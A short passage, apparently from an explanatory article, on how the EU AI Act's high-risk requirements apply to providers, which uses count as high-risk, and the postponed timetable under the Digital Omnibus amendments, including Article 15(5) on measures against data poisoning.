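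The duty falls mainly on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about people's creditworthiness. A refund assistant would normally fall outside these rules, but a bank that used AgentTune's loan-approval template on individual applicants would probably be covered.

The requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Article 15(5) requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate and follows the same timetable.
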